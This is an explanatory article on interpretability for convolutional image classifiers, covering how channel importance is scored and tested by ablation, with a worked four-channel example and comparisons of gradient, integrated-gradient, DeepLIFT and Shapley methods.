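# Ranking and ablating feature maps in convolutional networks: what channel importance shows about a classifier's decisions

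## Feature maps, importance and ablation: the terms and a small example

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns to process images from labelled examples. As a classifier, it assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or types of room. To do this, it computes many intermediate grids of numbers, called channels or feature maps. Some channels affect the answer more than others, and many studies try to rank them by importance. Researchers usually check a ranking by ablation, which means disabling the channels at the top or bottom of the list, running the network again and measuring how much worse it performs.

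Ablation comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage or silence tissue and observe which abilities decline. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically difficult. In an artificial network, an experimenter can switch off any part exactly and record the activity of all the rest.

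### From pixels to logits

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across them. A filter is a block of learned weights; at each position it multiplies the patch of image beneath it by those weights and adds up the products. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the output of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ as

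$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch and $w_k$ the filter's weights. The comparison with zero is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns every negative result into zero. As $i$ and $j$ run over the image, the outputs of filter $k$ fill one two-dimensional grid, and that grid is channel $k$. The next layer treats the stack of channels as its own input image. Its filters reach through the whole stack, so a 3×3 filter that follows a layer of 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and each new channel mixes all the old ones.

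*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a layer's output as a cube. Width and height give the position in the image, and each slice through the depth is one channel. Channels in early layers typically respond to edges and textures, while those in later layers respond to more complex things such as a dog's head. ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), starts with 64 channels of 112×112 values and ends with 2,048 channels of 7×7. Its 49 main convolutional layers together compute 22,720 channels for every image.

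Two further parts of such a network affect what it means to remove a channel. One is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, place between the filter and the ReLU. During training it rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of images, then multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Each channel has its own pair. After training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ stay fixed, and the step reduces to a linear formula:

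$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. It follows that the size of a filter's weights does not settle how strong its channel is, since $\gamma$ rescales it afterwards. It also follows that setting the filter's weights to zero need not empty the channel. The formula still returns a constant when $x = 0$, and if that constant is positive it passes through the ReLU.

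The other part is the residual connection. A block of layers in a ResNet computes some function $F(x)$ of its input and then adds the input back, so the output is $F(x) + x$. The addition is done channel by channel, so channel 17 of the output is channel 17 of the input plus channel 17 of $F(x)$. Ablating the channel inside the block removes only the $F(x)$ term, and the residual connection still carries the input's values forward. Ablating it after the addition removes both. Anyone who reports that channel 17 is unimportant therefore needs to say whether they ablated it before or after the addition.

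Global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and replaces each channel with the average of its values. Lin and colleagues introduced it to replace the large, fully connected layers that networks then used at this stage, which tended to overfit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their network's error rate was 10.41% with pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer. Pooling discards the position of a pattern and keeps only its average strength. In ResNet-50, it leaves 2,048 numbers, one per channel.

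The final layer turns these numbers into a score for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write it in the form that the rest of this subject relies on. If $a_k$ is the pooled activation of channel $k$ and $w_{ck}$ the weight that connects it to class $c$, the class score, or logit, is

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k$$

and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Most networks also add a constant to each logit, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. They describe the weight $w_{ck}$ as the "importance" of channel $k$ for class $c$, which makes it about the simplest importance score there is.

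### Four channels and two classes

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much the word "importance" leaves out. It has four channels in its last convolutional layer, two classes (cat and dog) and no bias terms. For one photograph of a cat, the pooled activations are 4, 2, 2 and 1.

| Channel | Pooled activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Adds to cat logit | Adds to dog logit | Adds to margin |
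|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The cat logit is 5 and the dog logit is 2.5, so the network correctly classifies the image as a cat. The margin, defined as the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 2.5. With two classes, the probability of cat depends only on the margin and equals $1/(1+e^{-2.5}) = 0.924$.

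Channel 1 is the most active of the four, and it raises both logits by the same amount. It might respond to fur, which cats and dogs share. All the evidence for cat over dog comes from channels 2 and 3, in equal parts. Channel 4 lowers the cat logit and slightly raises the dog logit.

### What "important" leaves open

Ranking channels means giving each one an importance score and sorting by it. Ablating a channel means replacing its activations with values that no longer depend on the image. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) do this by clamping an entire feature map, which they call a "unit", to a fixed value. The damage is the change that ablation causes in a stated outcome. Damage can itself serve as the importance score if there is time to ablate every channel in turn. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in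 Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses this method on single neurons, measuring accuracy on an independent test set after each removal.

The damage from ablating a channel depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose ablation replaces a channel's values with zeros. Removing channel 1, 2 or 3 lowers the cat logit from 5 to 3, so the three tie for most important by that measure. But removing channel 1 also lowers the dog logit by 2, so the margin stays at 2.5 and channel 1 has no importance by that measure. Removing channel 2 cuts the margin to 0.5 and the probability of cat to 0.622. It also raises the loss, the quantity that training minimises (here the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), from 0.079 to 0.474. Removing channel 4 raises the margin to 4, so its damage is negative. If the outcome is accuracy, all four channels score zero, because the network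 still predicts "cat" whichever single channel is removed.

The same thing happens in full-sized networks. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) scored the channels in one layer of VGG16, a standard classifier, by their influence on how it labeled a photograph of a sports car. For the "sports car" output alone, the two most influential channels corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car. For the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, the top channel corresponded to the hard roof. Both rankings are correct, but they measure influence on different outcomes.

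A second choice is which images to use. Leino and colleagues distinguish between a single image, which can show why that image received its label, all images of one class, and a whole dataset. A channel can rank high on one of these and low on another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops, and these two classes account for about half of it. Some rankings do carry over from few images to many. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) marks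 the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranks all channels by their association with that region. It then applies this fixed order to every Birman test image, where channels from different parts of the ranking have clearly different effects on the predictions.

The third choice is the alternative, meaning the values that replace the channel's own. Options include zero, the channel's average over a dataset, and its activations on a different image. If channel 2 averaged exactly 2 over the dataset, replacing its values with that average would leave the margin for this photograph unchanged, whereas replacing them with zero lowers the margin by 2 points.

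These choices are familiar from the wider study of machine-learning explanations. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 existing methods, most of which remove input features such as pixels, differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the feature's influence. The researchers built more than 60 new methods by recombining these options. A claim that a channel is important is likewise incomplete until its author names the outcome, the images and the alternative.

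### Necessary and sufficient channels

An experimenter can use ablation to test whether a set of channels is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The set is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when all other channels are removed.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with two logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide that deals with language models, though the point is general. In an AND gate, the output needs both A and B, so each part is necessary but not sufficient. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so each is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who removes the parts of an OR gate one at a time therefore sees no damage and may conclude that neither part matters.

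Channels 2 and 3 of the small example form an OR gate for the answer "cat", so at least one of them is necessary but not both. With channel 2 alone, the logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, and the answer is still "cat". The same holds for channel 3 alone. If either one is removed from the full network, cat still leads by 0.5. If both are removed, the logits become 1 for cat and 2.5 for dog, and the answer changes to "dog".

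When the behaviour of interest is a number, the definitions need a tolerance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) supplies one for input features, and it can also be applied to channels. Let $f(x)$ be the normal output, $f_S(x)$ the average output when only the set $S$ keeps its values and the rest are replaced by reference values, and $f_\emptyset$ the average output when everything is replaced. Then $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient if $f_S(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, and $\epsilon$-necessary if the output without $S$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. In the example, with the margin as output and zeros as reference, $f(x)$ is 2.5 and $f_\emptyset$ is 0. Keeping only channels 2 and 3 gives a margin of 4, and removing them gives −1.5, so the pair misses by 1.5 on both tests. If the set also includes channel 4, both differences are zero. Channels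 2 and 3 are therefore enough to explain the answer "cat", but explaining how confident the network is also requires channel 4, which counts against that answer.

Sufficient sets in real networks can be small. Leino and colleagues took a VGG16 layer of 4,096 units (single neurons here, since the layer is fully connected), kept those with the most influence on one class and set the others to zero. For the class "chainsaw", the reduced network recognised 71% of the chainsaw images with no false alarms, against 14% for the original, and as few as 1% of the units could match the original's performance. Discarding units could improve recognition because many of them presumably favoured rival classes. They also tried many set sizes and reported the best. The set they found is sufficient for telling chainsaws from everything else, which is a much narrower task than choosing among a thousand classes.

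### Why people rank channels

Most importance scores come from pruning, which shrinks a network so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. *An Effective Information Theoretic Framework for Channel Pruning* (2024) describes a typical procedure that scores the channels in each layer, sorts them and discards the lowest. The score has to identify the least important channels correctly, on average over all the images the network will process, but the reason they are dispensable does not matter. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed the bottom 74% of channels by their ranking with no loss of precision on ImageNet, the standard collection of a thousand classes. They also warn that channels that contribute little to a user's selected classes may still matter for others. Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that led to the answer. To make them, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues multiply each channel's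 grid by its weight for a class and add up the grids, so their score has to carry a sign and fit one image and one class, but it need not predict the effect of removing a channel.

Explaining a decision is the most demanding use of an importance score. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguish this use from pruning and ablate to learn how a network organises what it has learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. A single pruning score would hide this pattern. To explain a decision, a score has to put the right channels at the top of the ranking and give the correct direction of each effect. It should also be specific to that decision. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*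 (2026) measures this specificity in vision transformers, a newer type of image model whose hidden dimensions it treats as channels, by subtracting the effect of off-target ablations from that of on-target ones. A channel such as number 1 in the example, which is active on every furry animal, could rank high for pruning without explaining why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

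## Computing an importance score for each channel

Researchers compute importance scores from a filter's weights, a channel's activations, the gradients of an output with respect to those activations, or the network's output when channels are removed. The computation required increases roughly in that order, from a sum over stored weights to a calculation that took a cluster of 100 machines 21 hours. The scores that need less computation can be used for pruning, but explaining a single decision requires gradients or channel removal, because weights and raw activations do not show whether a channel raised or lowered a class's score.

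### Scores from the weights

The simplest score needs no images. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, add up the absolute values of all the weights in a filter, a sum known as its L1 norm:

$$s_k = \sum_i |w_{k,i}|$$

Li and colleagues rank the filters in a layer by this score and delete the lowest, along with the channels they produce and the weights in the next layer that multiply those channels. They reason that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations compared with the rest of the layer. Using the L2 norm, which uses squares instead of absolute values, made no noticeable difference to which filters they selected.

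Filters in different layers have different numbers of weights, so their norms can be compared only within a layer. Even within a layer, the comparison can be uninformative. Most filter norms in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 lie between 0.8 and 1.0, according to *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018). Any cut-off in that range separates filters with almost equal norms, and even the filter with the smallest norm still contributes a good deal.

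Batch normalisation causes a more basic problem because it divides out the overall scale of a filter's weights. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the filter's L1 norm ten times larger, but the channel's output after normalisation stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of the constant $\epsilon$.

The learned scale $\gamma$ acts after that division, so it avoids the problem. Over the training images, channel $k$ has a standard deviation of about $|\gamma_k|$ just before the ReLU, so a channel with $\gamma_k$ near zero hardly varies from one image to the next. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes several methods that use $|\gamma_k|$ as the score. These methods add a penalty during training that pushes many of the scales towards zero, then remove the channels whose scale falls below a threshold. But this score also depends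 on an arbitrary choice of units. Halving a channel's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and doubling the weights that multiply it in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the channel's score.

Pruning researchers still use norms despite these weaknesses. Ghimire, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration*, rank the filters in each layer by L1 norm, by L2 norm and by two measures of each filter's similarity to the others in its layer. The similarity measures are meant to catch duplicates, since two identical filters with large weights both have high norms even if one would be enough. At each step, they try removing the lowest-ranked filters under each criterion, measure the loss on a small random sample of training images, and keep the removal that raises the loss least. They compare the criteria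 this way because there is no widely accepted rule for choosing one.

### Scores from the activations

Running the network on $N$ images and averaging each channel over its $M$ positions gives the mean activation:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a^{(n)}_{k,m}$$

where $a^{(n)}_{k,m}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $m$ on image $n$. One forward pass per image supplies the score for every channel in the network. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, include it in a comparison of pruning criteria, on the assumption that a feature detector with a weak output is unimportant for the task. A related score is the share of zeros, the fraction of all positions and images at which the ReLU has set the channel to zero. A high share counts against the channel. Molchanov and colleagues note that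 channels in the first layers have similar shares of zeros whatever the network's task, because these layers learn much the same edge filters each time.

Both scores can be badly misleading for some channels. A channel that equals 10 at every position of every image has a high mean and no zeros, but it carries no information about which image the network is processing. Its standard deviation, another of the criteria in the 2016 comparison, is zero. A channel that responds only to one rare breed of dog has a low mean and a high share of zeros, but may still be vital for recognising that breed. Class selectivity is an activation score designed to pick out such channels. It compares a channel's response to the class that activates it most with its response to the other classes.

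Activations after a ReLU are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a channel raises or lowers the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* points out that a highly active channel may be lowering it. In the four-channel example, mean activation ranks channel 1 first.

### Gradient times activation

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one activation changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks use in training, computes the gradients for all activations in a single backward pass. Multiplying each gradient by its activation and adding up over the grid gives the score

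$$T_k = \sum_{m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{k,m}}\, a_{k,m}$$

where $y$ is the outcome of interest, such as a logit, the margin or the loss. If $y$ followed a straight line as the channel shrank to zero, it would fall by the slope times the distance, which is $T_k$. The score is therefore an estimate of the effect of removing the channel and putting zeros in its place. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. Its error comes from curvature, and for a single activation equals half the second derivative, taken somewhere along the way, times $a^2$. Molchanov and colleagues leave this term out because it is expensive to compute, and because they expect it to be small in networks with ReLUs.

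Removing each of ResNet-50's 22,720 channels in turn and testing each resulting network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 1.1 billion forward passes. Gradient times activation scores all the channels with only 50,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

For pruning, Molchanov and colleagues take $y$ to be the loss, divide the sum by the number of positions $M$, take the absolute value for each image and average over images. Without the absolute value, scores would largely cancel across images, even for a channel with a strong effect on each one, because training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero. To compare layers, they divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This gives all layers the same overall weight, an assumption they dropped in their 2019 paper because it fails in networks with residual connections.

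The four-channel example shows how much the choice of outcome matters. All numbers are for the same photograph, and the logits and probabilities are the ones calculated earlier.

| Score | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation, cat logit | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation, margin | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
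| Rise in loss on removal, estimated from the gradient | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 | −0.114 |
| Rise in loss on removal, actual | 0 | 0.395 | 0.395 | −0.061 |

The most active channel adds 2 to both the cat and dog logits, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The gradient of the margin (the cat logit minus the dog logit) is therefore the one to use for explaining why the network chose "cat" over "dog", and it requires no extra computation.

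With many classes, there may be no single competing class whose contribution can be subtracted. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, subtract a neuron's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each one. A neuron that raises every logit equally does not change the probabilities, and this correction gives it a score of zero. For the class "cat" in the example, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and −0.75, each half the contribution to the margin.

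The estimates in the logit and margin rows are exact because only a linear layer separates these channels from the logits. The loss estimates rank the channels correctly here, but their sizes are wrong even in this tiny network because the loss is not linear in the logits. The estimate for channel 2 is less than half the true figure, since the loss climbs more steeply as the margin shrinks. For channel 4, the estimated fall of 0.114 would take the loss from 0.079 to below zero, which is impossible.

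### Channel weights in heatmap methods

Grad-CAM, a popular way of drawing heatmaps, uses the gradient without the activation. Its weight for channel $k$ and class $c$ is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_m \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_{k,m}}$$

as Feng, Ji and colleagues (2024) write it in *Cluster-CAM*, which sets out the formulas of ten such methods side by side. When the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at each of the $M$ positions is $w_{ck}/M$ and the sum is simply $w_{ck}$. Grad-CAM thus gives the same channel weights as the original method of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, and extends it to networks with other final layers.

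This weight is a slope, so it does not depend on how active the channel is. In the example, the weights are 0.5, 1, 1 and −1. Channel 4's weight has the same magnitude as those of channels 2 and 3, although channel 4 is half as active and moves the cat logit half as far. This does no harm in a heatmap, because the method then multiplies each channel's grid by its weight. To rank channels, a researcher has to do the same multiplication before sorting. A variant, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients, giving more weight to positions where the channel is more active. Multiplying that average by the channel's total activation gives exactly the score $T_k$.

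Ablation-CAM weights each channel by the relative drop in the logit when that channel is removed, instead of using the gradient. If $z_c$ is the normal logit and $z_{c,-k}$ is the logit with channel $k$ set to zero, the weight is $(z_c - z_{c,-k})/z_c$. For the cat logit, the four channels score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. Feng and colleagues explain that methods of this kind avoid the noisy or vanishing gradients that can spoil Grad-CAM, but need hundreds or thousands of forward passes per image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 requires 2,048 passes, one per channel. Each takes less compute than a full pass because only the part of the network after the removed channel has to run again, and that part is small after the last convolutional layer.

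### From a grid to one number

A gradient score starts as one value per position, and the way a researcher combines these values can change the ranking. For example, a channel might add 3 to a logit at one position, where it responds to an ear, and subtract 3 at another, where it responds to a similar shape in the background. These values sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 6. The score of 0 correctly predicts, to first order, how removing the whole channel would change the logit. It is misleading as a description of what the channel does on this image, because the channel moves the logit strongly at both positions.

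Keeping separate totals for a channel's positive and negative contributions prevents them from cancelling. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* does this for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 validation images, splitting contributions by sign before summing over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative ones, so much of their effect would cancel in a net sum. The two totals became less correlated towards the end of the network. In the final grid before global average pooling, a channel's contributions to a logit cannot cancel across positions, because every position has the same weight and no activation is negative.

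Contributions can also cancel when averaged over images. If a channel adds 2 to the cat logit on half the images and subtracts 2 on the other half, its mean contribution is zero, though it may be one of the most useful channels for telling cats from other animals. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, separate the classes in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each class. Each entry is the channel's weighted activation for that class, summed over positions and averaged over images. With 1,000 classes, a full table would take more than 1,000 runs through the dataset, so they offer a shortcut that fills each column using only images of that class, which takes one run. The resulting table no longer shows how a channel affects the cat logit on photographs of dogs.

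The same paper criticises heatmap methods for discarding negative values. In the four-channel example, that would delete channel 4, the only evidence against "cat". The paper warns that this can hide confounders, which are features that influence the answer without being part of the object.

Scores that multiply gradients by weights raise the same issue. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $w_s$ of a filter. Molchanov and colleagues consider two ways of scoring the filter in their 2019 paper:

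$$\Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_s (g_s w_s)^2$$

If two weights have products of 3 and −3, the square of the sum is 0 and the sum of the squares is 18. The square of the sum corresponds to removing the whole filter at once, but they found it unreliable for large sets of weights because average gradients approach zero by the end of training. They therefore add up the squares when scoring filter weights directly.

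They also describe a convenient alternative, a "gate" that multiplies each channel by 1 just after batch normalisation. The gradient at the gate shows how the loss would respond to turning the whole channel down, and the score works out as

$$I_k = \Big(\gamma_k \frac{\partial E}{\partial \gamma_k} + \beta_k \frac{\partial E}{\partial \beta_k}\Big)^2$$

where $E$ is the loss. Training computes both gradients anyway, so this score costs almost nothing extra. It also repairs the main weakness of using $|\gamma_k|$ alone. Halving $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ while doubling the next layer's weights doubles both gradients, and the score stays the same.

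### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients describe what happens close to the current activations. Suppose a later part of the network computes

$$y = \min(1,\, a+b)$$

from two channels with activations $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. The sum is 2 but the output stops at 1. A small change in $a$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is also 0. Removing $a$ altogether leaves $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so the damage from removal is 0 as well. The same goes for $b$. Both scores therefore rate the two inputs as worthless, although without them the output would be 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this function to show that gradients and single removals share the same blind spot. The technical name for it is saturation.

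Gradient times activation can also overstate importance. For example, suppose a ReLU subtracts 10 from its input $x$ and returns $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x = 10.1$, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.1, even though removing the input would lower the output by only 0.1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with both cases by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of information, and for images is often a black picture. For input $x$ with baseline $x'$, the score of component $i$ is

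$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the saturated example with a baseline of zero, both inputs rise from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Their sum, $2t$, reaches the ceiling at $t = 0.5$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in $a$, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5, and $b$ gets the same. The two scores add up to 1, the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. This can be used to check the calculation, since a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps and any gap between the sum and the difference is due to approximation error.

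The number of steps determines how much computation is needed. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared various settings with a 300-step reference on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and chose 128 steps. Current work on hidden channels sometimes uses far fewer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses 10 steps to compute attributions for the highest logit, then sums them over positions to get one number per channel. For 50,000 images, this still requires half a million gradient evaluations.

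### Conductance and DeepLIFT

The original method scores pixels. To apply it to channels, a researcher can treat a hidden layer as the input and choose baseline activations for it, such as zeros. The other option is to keep the baseline in the image and follow what happens inside the network as a black picture brightens into the photograph. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call the resulting score conductance. For a hidden neuron $h$ it is

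$$\mathrm{Cond}^h = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where the sum runs over pixels, and both gradients refer to the partly brightened picture. The product of gradients isolates the part of each pixel's effect that flows through $h$. The conductance of a channel is the sum over all neurons in its grid, and the conductances of a whole layer add up to the change in the output.

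Dhamdhere and colleagues found this formula slow to compute and limited one analysis to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2018 that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. With $n$ steps along the path, and $h_j$ the neuron's activation at step $j$, conductance is approximately

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big|_{j}\,(h_j - h_{j-1})$$

The method multiplies each neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation since the previous step, then sums these products over all the steps. One backward pass per step is enough for every neuron in the network.

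DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) doesn't need these steps. It runs the network once on a reference input and once on the real one, then replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, $a + b$ rises by 2 and $y$ by 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each input again receives 0.5. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds in a timing test on a small digit classifier, while conductance with 10 steps took 564 seconds, though faster batching would have narrowed the gap. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses DeepLIFT to weight the channels in heatmaps, as a quick substitute for the Shapley value.

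### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a network, the channels are the team and the earnings are some measure of performance $V$. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, explain the calculation for the filters of one layer, with accuracy as the measure. Start with all channels missing and put them back one at a time, in some order. Record how much $V$ changes when channel $k$ returns, repeat for every possible order, and take the average. Written as a formula for a set $N$ of $n$ channels, this is

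$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{k\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $S$ is the set of channels already present. The saturated example has only two orders. If $a$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $b$ adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, the roles swap. Each input averages 0.5.

For the same input $a$, the gradient and the single removal both give 0, while the two averaging methods give 0.5. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient of 0 means that a slight change in $a$ would not change the output. The removal score of 0 means that $a$ is not necessary as long as $b$ is present. The value of 0.5 is $a$'s share of the credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1. It does not predict the drop from removing $a$ alone, which is zero, but the shares of $a$ and $b$ add up to the drop from removing both.

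The two averaging methods agree here only because $a$ and $b$ are equal. If $b$ were 3, the sum would rise as $4t$ and reach the ceiling at $t = 0.25$, so integrated gradients would give 0.25 to $a$ and 0.75 to $b$, in proportion to their size. The Shapley values would stay at 0.5 each, because either input alone could still bring the output to its ceiling. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and call the choice between the results "somewhat subjective".

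In the four-channel example, the Shapley values for the margin are 0, 2, 2 and −1.5, the same as gradient times activation, because each channel changes the margin by a fixed amount. Shapley values are more useful when the outcome is whether the network outputs "cat". Removing any single channel leaves this outcome unchanged, so all four channels score zero by single removal. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer or a tie counts as 0, the Shapley values are 0.5 for channels 2 and 3 and 0 for channels 1 and 4. Averaging over orders thus shows that the network relies on channels 2 and 3 as substitutes for each other.

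An exact calculation is infeasible for real networks because the 64 channels of ResNet-50's first layer alone have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ subsets. Adamczewski and Park suggest limiting the size of the subsets or sampling channel orders at random. They also try a learned alternative, which gives each channel a multiplier and trains the multipliers while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the sampling approach work for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, at once. Their procedure starts from the full network and removes filters in a random order, replacing each by its mean output over a set of validation images. Each drop in performance counts as one sample for the filter just removed. Two shortcuts save most of the work:

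- Once performance falls below a threshold, the procedure stops and records zero for all remaining filters. In Inception-v3, removing a random 10% of the filters is enough to ruin accuracy, so this skips about 90% of each order.
- The procedure keeps a confidence interval for every filter's value and takes further samples only for those that might or might not belong in the top 100. On a smaller network, this cut the number of samples to about 9% of what plain sampling needed.

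The full calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou put the total at about 45 million forward passes, but the 3,000 orders of roughly 1,500 filters that they report would give 4.5 million, each on a batch of 128 images. They say conductance takes just as much computation, at 19 hours, but they ran a separate calculation for every filter. With the 2018 formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, Ghorbani and Zou's 100 images and 50 steps would take only 5,000 backward passes for all filters together.

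The early stopping rule also affects what the numbers mean. Because a network missing more than a tenth of its filters scores close to zero, almost all of a filter's value comes from states in which the rest of the network is nearly intact. In practice, the measure therefore averages a filter's effect over mildly damaged networks. Even these networks may be in states unlike anything in training, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raise for Shapley values of input features and that applies to removal in general.

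The method requires a lot of computation, but it works with any measure of performance, including those without gradients, such as accuracy on one class. It is also additive, meaning that a filter's value for the sum of two measures is the sum of its values for each. A researcher can therefore compute values image by image or class by class, combine them later, and get the same result as combining the measures first.

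### Which score for which question

| Question | Suitable score | Data and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which filters in a layer are likely to have weak outputs? | L1 norm of the filter, or batch-normalisation scale | Weights only |
| Which channels are most active, or active most often? | Mean activation, share of zeros | One forward pass per image |
| How would a logit respond to a slight change in this channel? | Gradient, Grad-CAM weight | One forward and one backward pass per image |
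| Roughly how much would the outcome change if this channel alone became zero? | Gradient × activation | One forward and one backward pass per image |
| Exactly how much would it change? | Removal of the channel, Ablation-CAM | One forward pass per channel and image |
| Why did the network choose this class over that one? | Gradient × activation or integrated gradients, applied to the margin | As for the score chosen |
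| How much of the change from a baseline to this image is due to this channel? | Integrated gradients, conductance, or DeepLIFT as a fast approximation | About 10 to 300 forward and backward passes per image; one backward pass for DeepLIFT |
| How much does this channel add on average, when other channels may be missing too? | Shapley value | Thousands of random orders, with up to one evaluation per channel in each |

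## Removing a channel: what to put in its place and what to compare with

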